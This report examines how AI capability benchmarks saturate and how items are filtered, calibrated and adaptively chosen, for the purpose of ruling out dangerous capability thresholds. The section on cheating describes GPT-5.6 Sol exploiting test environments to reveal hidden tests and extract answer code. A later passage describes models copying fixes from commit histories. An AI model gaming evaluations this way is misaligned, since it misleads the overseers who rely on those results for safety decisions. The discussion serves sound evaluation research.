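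The added tasks did not stay informative for long. In February, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated, which makes it hard to distinguish levels of capability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that METR brackets a model between easier tasks that it solves and harder ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper bound. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the method would need even longer tasks.

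In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and none exceeds 30 hours. In the terms of Bova and colleagues, test sensitivity drops sharply at around 16 hours, and the suite could hardly detect a threshold beyond that point.

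Some of the hard tasks were very useful before the suite ran out of them. METR published the success rates of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve. Opus 4.5 failed three of these tasks on every attempt. Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, solved one of the three every time, solved another 83% of the time, and never solved the third. An evaluator who dropped the three tasks because Opus 4.5 always failed them would have lost two of the clearest signs of progress.

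With so few tasks near the top, a handful of them can also strongly affect the result. Leaving out the suite's 34 public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, while the change for most other models is between 5% and 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from five machine learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these five.

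### How easy tasks shift the estimate at the top

Results on the easiest tasks can change the fitted horizon of a model that can do a day's work. In March 2026, METR tested this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

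The 50% horizon shrank because the fitted curve became steeper. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so each failure makes that curve very improbable and the fit becomes shallower. A shallow curve falls slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there is little evidence to correct it. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve can be steeper, staying high for longer and then falling faster. This is also why the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

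With these horizons, the shallow curve predicts that Opus 4.6 has roughly a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, and the steep curve predicts a chance above 99.5%. On a 30-hour task, the predictions are about 37% and 24%. The curves therefore differ by less than two percentage points on trivial tasks but by 13 points on the tasks that matter most for a high threshold.

This can't happen in the Rasch model, because the slope is fixed and an item that an AI model nearly always solves hardly affects its estimated ability. METR's version with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative it tried. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Removing the tasks that take people less than a minute changed the results by less than 10%, so a few hard-to-explain failures on somewhat longer tasks probably cause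 most of the distortion. Easy items may still be worth keeping to check the set-up, but they shouldn't determine a model's position near the top of the scale.

### Cheating and the top of the scale

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some intermediate submissions, Sol packaged exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

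An evaluator can count these cheating attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Depending on the choice, Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and METR considers none of the values reliable. The highest is nine times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it comes almost entirely from extrapolating the curve beyond the data. If the suite had included plenty of 50-hour and 100-hour tasks, it would still have mattered how the cheating attempts were scored, but failures on those tasks could have kept the highest estimate lower.

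According to The Decoder, METR still concluded that Sol was not far above the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR could not have concluded this from a horizon between 11 and 270 hours alone.

The suite is more dependable for tracking progress over time. Kwa and colleagues noted that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all of them together. They were therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result by allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either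 direction. That error matters little for forecasting, since it leaves the trend nearly unchanged, but it can prevent a clear answer about whether a model is above a threshold of, say, 20 hours.

In November 2026, METR added the harder tasks its suite had lacked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which focus on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse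 than people.

These tasks are again hard enough for the newest models to fail. However, the result on designing evaluations is at the floor, so it can't yet show whether one model is better at this than another. It is also harder to interpret than a failed software task, because the score depends on what METR's researchers consider useful. An evaluator would also have to decide what share of useful designs to expect from a model at the threshold.

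### Uniform failure and uniform success

Uniform failure on valid items supports a rule-out, while uniform success takes that support away without proving that the model has crossed the threshold.

The reason is where the items sit on the difficulty scale. Suppose the threshold is again at θ = 2, and the evaluator wants to use ten Rasch items of equal difficulty to tell a model at θ = 1 from one at θ = 3.

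| Difficulty of all ten items | θ = 1 solves all | θ = 3 solves all | θ = 1 fails all | θ = 3 fails all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −2 (far below the threshold) | 62% | 94% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| b = 2 (at the threshold) | 0.0002% | 4% | 4% | 0.0002% |
| b = 6 (far above the threshold) | almost 0 | almost 0 | 94% | 62% |

If the items are far below the threshold, ten successes multiply the odds that the model is above the threshold by only 1.5, because the weaker model would probably have solved them all too. Ten failures would be overwhelming evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the items are far above the threshold, ten successes would be overwhelming evidence that the model is above it, while ten failures would hardly distinguish the two models. If the items are at the threshold, either ten successes or ten failures would be almost conclusive.

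Dangerous-capability suites tend to resemble the top row of the table because their items are usually simpler than the real activity. Adding harder items to avoid a ceiling effect makes a suite more like the lower rows. The new suite can distinguish stronger models, but failure on all its items is weaker evidence for ruling out the capability.

The condition that the items are valid is important here because a model can fail an item for many reasons besides a lack of ability. The item may be faulty, a tool may break, or the model may run out of tokens. METR checks its runs for token exhaustion and cheating before it fits a horizon. There are fewer ways for a model to pass an item without having the ability, mainly guessing, cheating and having seen the answer in training. So although failures on simple items are in principle the stronger evidence, evaluators have to do more to establish that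 those failures reflect a lack of ability.

### What Anthropic used after its tests saturated

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic acknowledged that it could no longer use these tests to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The saturated tests didn't show that the model had crossed it either, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 people. METR discussed this reliance on the survey in its review. People who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that no automated test covers. But colleagues share information and assumptions, so their 16 answers provide less evidence than 16 independent measurements would. A survey also gives no success rate that an evaluator could compare with the next model's.

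Later assessments focus more directly on how a model affects the pace of research. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary that also appears in Anthropic's system card. METR set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The capability testing used only five tasks over ten business days. One task was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR stated that it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

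The system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up from AI at a factor of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). In November, METR followed with a longer investigation based on access to internal information. It estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

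A speed-up has no maximum score, so a measure of this kind can't saturate the way a suite does. But an interval from 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the speed-up is above or below a threshold near a factor of 2. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the estimate still depends on someone supplying items that the newest models fail. Outsiders also have trouble checking the estimate because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

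OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stays closer to individual tasks by estimating how often the company's agents complete its own real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates can still move in either direction, and new tasks arrive as the research advances. The rates also average over large differences between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. To use such figures for a rule-out, an evaluator would have to say in advance what success rate a model at the threshold would reach, and on which kinds of task.

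## Filtering items by their past success rates

Most published filters start with a large pool of items and keep those whose success rates among earlier models look useful for telling models apart. They do not refer to a capability threshold. This method takes little effort, because the earlier models' results often exist already, and it works well for ranking. It is less suited to rule-outs, because it usually discards items that earlier models failed.

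### Filters in use

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used the results of more than 5,000 language models to compress six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 739. It began by removing items whose results had a standard deviation below 1%, items with an average accuracy above 95%, and items whose results were almost uncorrelated with the score on the whole benchmark (a correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 for five of the six benchmarks). The final 739 items reproduced a model's average score across all six benchmarks with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points.

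These rules set no lower limit on accuracy, but they still remove most items that nearly every model fails. With 5,000 models, an item needs only one success to pass the 1% rule. The correlation rule is stricter. If the one successful model has a total score two standard deviations above average, the item's correlation with the total is only about 0.03. At least four models that strong would have to solve the item for it to stay. The correlation rule therefore can't distinguish an item that only the best model can solve from one that a model solved by luck.

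Other filters remove only items that are too easy. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about the knowledge needed to teach reading and tried them on a reference panel of ten models, the set whose results decide which items stay. They cut the Kiswahili items from 307 to 150. All ten models had solved 85 of the 157 removed items, and 217 of the 237 removed from the English set. They kept the items that no model solved and flagged them for expert review.

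Some benchmark builders make a benchmark harder by removing items that strong models answer correctly. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test. Its developers ran eight models on each question and removed the 5,886 questions that most of the models answered correctly.

A middle-band filter removes items with very high or very low success rates. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how many tokens models need to solve a problem, drops items that nearly all or almost no models solve. It then ranks the rest by how much token use varies between models. The most thorough test of a middle band so far was on agents, where filtering saves the most because each attempt is expensive.

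### A test of the 30–70% band

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a rule of running a new agent only on tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold (also called a harness). The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and each of 101 agents attempted every task five times. The other seven benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 13 to 38 agents each and mostly a single attempt per task. Running one agent on those seven costs around $800.

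Ndzomga chose the 30–70% success-rate band before looking at the results, aiming to halve the number of tasks. This band is narrower than item response theory requires. In the Rasch model, an item still has half of the maximum Fisher information at success probabilities of about 15% and 85%.

To avoid flattering the rule, Ndzomga used nested cross-validation. In each round, he set some agents aside, selected tasks using only the remaining agents, and then checked how well results on those tasks predicted the full-benchmark results of the agents set aside. He compared the band with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks:

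- the easiest tasks
- the hardest tasks
- a random sample
- a sample spread evenly over difficulty levels
- a "greedy" selection that adds whichever task most improves the prediction of scores

Two measures summarise the results. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the selected tasks rank the agents in the same order as the full benchmark. R² measures how well the selected tasks predict the agents' scores on the full benchmark. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score, and negative for worse predictions.

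| Agents set aside | Rank correlation ρ | Score prediction R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, within one scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, across all scaffolds | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, predicted from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents that use one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random 20% | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The predicted rankings stay accurate in every row, while R² for score prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.54. These figures come from the best selection method on each benchmark, so they don't describe the 30–70% band alone. Averaged over all the methods, the results are lower but follow the same pattern, with ρ ranging from 0.85 to 0.91 and R² from 0.46 to 0.74.

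The lowest R² may partly reflect small test groups. A random 20% of 13 agents is only two or three, so one bad prediction can lower R² sharply. The fall to 0.65 for an unfamiliar scaffold is more worrying for evaluators, who often test a new model in a new harness. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, R² became negative under this test while ρ stayed above 0.90.

The band did better than the alternatives, with an average ρ of 0.91 and an average R² of 0.67 across all eight benchmarks. The easiest tasks came next, with 0.89 and 0.63. They did well mainly because most tasks on several benchmarks are hard, so the easiest ones fall inside the band. Random samples had an average ρ of 0.82. The hardest tasks did far worse, with a ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36, because tasks that every agent fails can't be used to rank the agents.

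On the seven benchmarks with enough tasks in the band, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Its average ρ was 0.94, a modest gain over the 0.88 for random samples of the same size. Some agreement with the full benchmark's ranking is built in, since the selected tasks are part of that benchmark. The rule's bigger advantage is that it protects against an unlucky draw. The worst random sample from Online Mind2Web had a ρ of only 0.54, while the rule's ρ was at least 0.87 on all seven benchmarks.

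The eighth benchmark, SciCode, consists of research programming problems that are mostly too hard for the agents. Only 4 of its 65 tasks fell in the band, and ranking agents on those four gave a ρ of 0.74. Ndzomga excluded SciCode from the main results for the band. He recommends widening the band to as much as 15–85% when fewer than 10% of the tasks fall in it, and considers the method inappropriate if that still leaves too few. Dangerous-capability suites can easily have the same shortage, because their builders often want items that current models fail.

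Narrow success-rate bands can fail even with many more attempts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared 15 filters on four categories of 500 items each, using nine models and 40 attempts per model on each item. In the category of refusing harmful requests, keeping items with an average success rate of 30–70% left 84 items. A Rasch model fitted to those items predicted held-out results worse than guessing 50% every time. The same band passed this check in the other three categories, but a 40–60% band failed it in three of the four.

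An average over the panel can also hide differences between models. If five of nine models always solve an item and four always fail it, the average is 56%, in the middle of the band, even though no model has mixed results. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a filter based on each model's own success rate.

### A correct ranking can give the wrong decision

Suppose three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on a full suite, and an evaluator uses a reduced suite to predict scores of 40%, 50% and 60%. The predictions rank the models correctly, so ρ is 1, but each is ten percentage points too high, so R² is −0.5. If the developer has to add safeguards at 45%, the predictions would trigger them for two models, although only one scores above 45% on the full suite.

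Ndzomga explains the difference between the two measures in a similar way. A new scaffold may raise or stretch all the scores without changing their order, which ruins score predictions but not rankings. He also argues that rankings are the better target because absolute scores are biased even on the full benchmark. For example, tasks are a convenience sample, and graders sometimes accept wrong answers. This is a good reason for a leaderboard to report rankings. But a developer with a capability threshold still needs an absolute level, and Ndzomga lists absolute capability claims among the unsuitable uses of his method.

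A ranking can occasionally support the conclusion that a model is below the threshold. If evaluators have established that one model is below the threshold, and a new model ranks clearly below it on relevant tasks, the new model is probably below the threshold too. This could work for a smaller or cheaper model, but not for a developer's most capable model yet, which is usually the one evaluators are unsure about.

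Test items chosen to preserve a benchmark's ranking of models also preserve that ranking's faults. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared several benchmark rankings of large models with a ranking by helpfulness, as judged by another AI model. The full set of benchmarks put 54% of model pairs in the same order as the helpfulness ranking, and metabench's selection did so for 56%, while guessing would give 50%.

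### Errors in the selection

Filtering by success rates from only a few attempts can remove informative items. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item, three attempts will all succeed or all fail 25% of the time. An evaluator who drops items with uniform results would lose a quarter of the items best matched to the model.

| True success probability | Uniform after 3 attempts | After 5 | After 10 |
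|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Pooling results from many models helps, but estimates from a small pool are still noisy. If five agents each attempt a task once and each has a 50% chance of success, the observed rate falls between 30% and 70% only 62.5% of the time. Ndzomga considers 5 to 10 agents enough for a first estimate and about 15 necessary for a stable selection. Single runs are unreliable even for comparing whole models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran models and reasoning strategies 30 times each and found that their scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse a ranking.

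Selection on noisy results also leads to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when repeated. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each of 100 items. If it attempts each item three times, it will fail about 51 of them every time. If the evaluator keeps those 51 as a "hard set", the model's recorded score on them is 0%, but it would score about 20% on fresh attempts. A new model with the same ability would also score about 20%, which would look like a large improvement. The evaluator can avoid this error by running the old model again on the selected items and comparing the new model with those fresh results.

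More attempts don't remove the dependence on the reference panel. Suppose all the panel's models have about the same ability and the items follow the Rasch model. A 30–70% band then keeps items whose difficulty is within 0.85 units of that ability. A model at a capability threshold two units higher would solve each of these items between 76% and 95% of the time, so its score would be close to the suite's ceiling when the decision had to be made. The filter also removes items whose difficulty equals the threshold, because the panel solves them only 12% of the time.

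Real panels are more varied, which widens the range of difficulties that survive, but a large panel isn't necessarily varied. Kipnis and colleagues point out that many of their models are fine-tuned versions of others, so in the extreme case the analysis resembles testing batches of clones. Lelièvre and colleagues checked how much their selection depended on the panel by repeating it with each possible pair of models left out. On average, an item in their final set was selected again in about 90% of the 45 repetitions. This is reassuring about those ten models, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model much stronger than any of them.

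A selection also goes out of date. Ndzomga found that the selection's quality declined over three and a half months as new agents arrived, and that a large jump in capability could invalidate it faster than gradual progress. He recommends occasionally running the full benchmark, particularly after such a jump. Developers most need reliable results from a dangerous-capability evaluation at that point.

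### Models used for screening

Screening can put the models used for it at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally able models each know the answers to half of 100 obscure questions, independently of each other. If the evaluator removes every question the first model answers correctly, that model scores 0 on the remaining 50, while the second still answers about 25 correctly.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined test sets built by removing examples that were easy for a strong "adversary" model. These sets could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary. Screening against the strongest adversaries also narrowed the scores on two tests of logical inference to a range of 35% to 45%, where a few more correct answers could change a model's rank considerably.

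A more recent check was less conclusive. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, compared 15 models from the five model families used in its filtering with three models from other families. Two of the five families had elevated scores. The filtering may have given them an advantage, but both are also known for strong safety training, which could explain their higher scores. With only three outside models, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

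A developer is most likely to err by underestimating its own models. If it screens items with its current model, the remaining items are concentrated on that model's weaknesses, and a successor trained on similar data may share some of them. The successor would then seem farther from the threshold than it is. Screening with several unrelated models, or choosing items by their content or by how long people take to complete them, reduces this problem.

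### Four explanations for uniform failure

Before removing an item that a model always fails, an evaluator should find out why it fails. The explanations call for different checks:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The item is faulty | Run a known correct solution through the scorer, and ask an expert to solve the item from the instructions alone |
| The set-up is too restrictive | Read the attempts for refusals, missing tools and exhausted budgets, then lift the restriction and try again |
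| The model has a low but real success probability | Make many more attempts in the same set-up |
| The model lacks the ability | Exclude the explanations above, then see whether the model also fails easier versions of the item |

Models' wrong answers can sometimes reveal a faulty item. Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to certain questions. The answer was a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. Random mistakes would have been more scattered, so agreement among failing models is a good reason to check the answer key.

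A similar problem can arise when software reads the model's answers. In the Kiswahili test, the scoring program couldn't interpret 34 of the 135 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Lelièvre and colleagues had another model read those 34, and 31 were correct. Counting all 34 as failures would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 81% to 59%.

The clearest way to exclude faulty items is to establish that people can solve them before looking at any model's results. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, did this for 2,876 questions about images. Three people, working independently, all had to answer each question correctly, and reviewers checked that the image supported exactly one answer. Su and colleagues then removed questions that models found too easy. The best model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions at least once in three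 attempts. Because the questions had passed the earlier checks, most of the failures probably reflect the models or their set-up rather than faulty questions.

Even after such checks, a model can fail an item because of the test set-up rather than a lack of ability. Some of the models in that study received images at reduced resolution, and Su and colleagues warn that resizing may affect fine visual detail. A model that fails to read a tiny label may never have received a legible image of it. Similarly, a model could fail a dangerous-capability item because a network tool doesn't work or because its safety training makes it refuse to start. A refusal shows how the model behaves with its current safeguards, but not what it could do if someone removed them.

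No number of failures proves that a model's success probability is zero, so an evaluator has to rule out other explanations before concluding that the model can't solve an item. This conclusion is more credible if the model also fails easier versions of the item and a larger budget makes no difference. An item can have more than one problem, so after fixing a scorer, the evaluator still has to check the budget and the tools.

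### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

The best evidence on how often failed items are faulty comes from two audits by OpenAI. Both examined benchmarks built from real changes to open-source software. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, selected after three experts reviewed each candidate for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that it did not ask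 for. One set of tests, for instance, imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so most correct solutions would fail.

These were problems that o3 often failed, a larger group than those it always failed, for which OpenAI gives no separate figure. If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved legitimately, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best models had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so progress may have seemed to slow largely because they were approaching this lower ceiling.

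OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of all tasks), while human engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%). In one broken task, the instructions show a line starting with one space, but the hidden tests require two.

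Reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so they could not have found faults that the filter missed. Models can also pass some broken tasks. Frontier models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Removing only the items that models fail would leave these tasks in.

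### Whether to remove failed items

The audits are strong evidence against trusting often-failed items. More than half of the often-failed problems in a carefully checked benchmark were faulty, and Ndzomga's results show that even valid hard tasks contribute little to a ranking. Removing often-failed items saves money and makes a leaderboard more accurate.

Faulty items are especially harmful when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model fails them whatever its ability and so looks less capable. Suppose a model fails ten hard items, with one attempt at each, and a model at the threshold would have a 50% chance of passing each valid item. A model at the threshold would fail all ten only 0.1% of the time if every item were valid, but 6% of the time if six were faulty. Keeping every failed item is therefore risky, because it can make the evidence against dangerous capability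 look much stronger than it is.

But removing every failed item would also have discarded the roughly 56 audited problems in which the engineers found no material fault. A stronger model could still show progress on valid items like these, and ruling out a capability depends on models failing them.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI's fault rates apply elsewhere. Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one specific change, which is why so many of the tests are too strict. Evaluators who write items for a specific purpose and try them on people first should produce fewer faulty items. When experts reviewed all 140 candidate items for the English literacy test, they dropped 3 and rewrote 7. But those numbers cover easy and hard items together, and the fault rate is probably higher among items that models fail, because faults can cause failures.

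For a threshold decision, the evaluator should therefore audit failed items and keep the valid ones. Expert review is expensive, but a dangerous-capability suite may have only a few dozen hard items, and the harm from a wrong decision about a dangerous model could far outweigh the cost of the reviews. AI agents can also do part of the work, as they did in OpenAI's second audit. If the evaluator can't afford to review every failed item, it is better to review a random sample and reduce confidence accordingly in any conclusion that the model lacks the capability than to assume that the items are all valid or all broken.

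### When every attempt succeeds

Uniform success also has several explanations, the simplest being that the item is easy. If weaker models solve it too, along with new items of the same kind, the evaluator can drop it from a ranking without much loss.

Leaked answers are harder to detect, because they produce the same record. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Evaluators can check for leaks by questioning models this way, or by writing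 new versions of an item and seeing whether the success rate falls.

A model may also cheat during the attempt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Evaluators can usually detect this by reading the attempts, and can prevent it by removing the history from the test environment. As with METR's time horizons, they also have to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

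A filter that removes every item models solve will remove the easy ones, but it can also remove items whose answers have leaked. A leaked item may test exactly the ability that the threshold concerns, and a new version of it could still show whether a model has that ability. Solved items are therefore also worth checking for leaks, starting with those that experts expected to be hard.

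## Choosing and generating items during the test

An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's earlier results, whereas a filter picks the same items for every model before testing starts. Strong models therefore get harder items than weak ones, and few results are predictable. Some recent methods also write new items when the existing ones are too easy or too hard. Most of these methods match item difficulty to the model's ability, which may be far from the level at which evaluators have to make a decision.

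### Four steps of an adaptive test

Evaluators first run a reference panel on the whole pool of items and estimate the items' difficulties, a step called calibration. They then test each new model as follows:

1. Start from a prior for the model's ability.
2. Choose the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of ability. Among Rasch items, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
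3. Run the model on that item and update the estimate.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

The table follows a model that fails its first two items. The prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pool has several Rasch items at every tenth of a unit.

| Step | Item difficulty | Result | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
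|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | failure | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.4 | failure | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | −0.7 | success | −0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | −0.4 | failure | −0.69 | 0.71 |

Each failure leads to an easier item and each success to a harder one. The prior keeps the two initial failures from sending the estimate to minus infinity. The prior counts as one unit of information and each item adds at most 0.25, so the model needs at least nine more items, or 13 in total, to reach a standard error of 0.5. If every item's difficulty were two units above the model's ability, reaching that standard error would take about 29 items.

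### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues call their version of this procedure Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated it with 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results, and fitted a separate scale for each of six benchmarks. They then tested six other models, each at between 61 and 94 checkpoints during training.

They compared adaptive testing with randomly chosen items, which they scored both by the share of correct answers and by estimated ability. The first measure in the table is the gap between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same capability. The second is how much the score jumps between neighbouring points in training. The third is the rank correlation between training progress and score, which drops when a benchmark is saturated.

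| Items per benchmark | Method | Rank error (lower is better) | Jumps (lower is better) | Correlation with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 500 | Random items, share correct | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random items, ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
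| 500 | Adaptive items, ability | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

Ten adaptively chosen items did nearly as well as 500 random items scored by the share correct. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, adaptive testing had a lower rank error and smaller jumps with one-fiftieth as many items. Most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from using the ability scale, while choosing items adaptively did more to reduce noise.

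Adaptive testing can also delay saturation. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. HellaSwag still had items hard enough to detect the improvement, but they had little effect on average accuracy. No selection method could have helped if the pool had lacked such items.

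When Hofmann and colleagues tested OLMo1-7B, a small open model, on HellaSwag at different points in its training, the chosen items changed much as the earlier simulation predicted. The test always began with the same item. The model failed it at the first few points and got easier items next, but after the eleventh point it passed and got harder ones. The number of items needed for a given precision also changed, from around 20 at the start of training to more than 80 midway, so any fixed number would have been more than necessary at one stage or too few at another.

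### Adaptive and fixed subsets of safety benchmarks

Adaptive testing gives each model different items, which makes results harder to compare item by item than with a fixed subset. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared the two approaches on six safety benchmarks, where a success is a safe response and "ability" means how safely a model behaves. They built their best fixed subsets by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the calibration models' standard errors, then checked how well each method ranked ten other models.

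The table shows the rank correlation with the full benchmark at the smallest tested number of items for which adaptive testing reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, adaptive testing had not reached 0.90 when the search stopped at 3,000 items.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
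| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The fixed subsets were at most 0.05 behind, a small loss given that every model gets the same items. Random selection did as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 items. A fixed subset drawn equally from four difficulty levels also did better on SafetyBench, at 0.91, so concentrating on the most informative items may have left part of the benchmark untested.

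WMDP-Bio is the closest of the six to a dangerous-capability test, because its questions cover biology relevant to weapons and its scoring counts a wrong answer as safe. Adaptive testing beat random selection by only 0.04 on WMDP-Bio, so the large savings on AIR-Bench may not carry over to the suites that matter most for thresholds.

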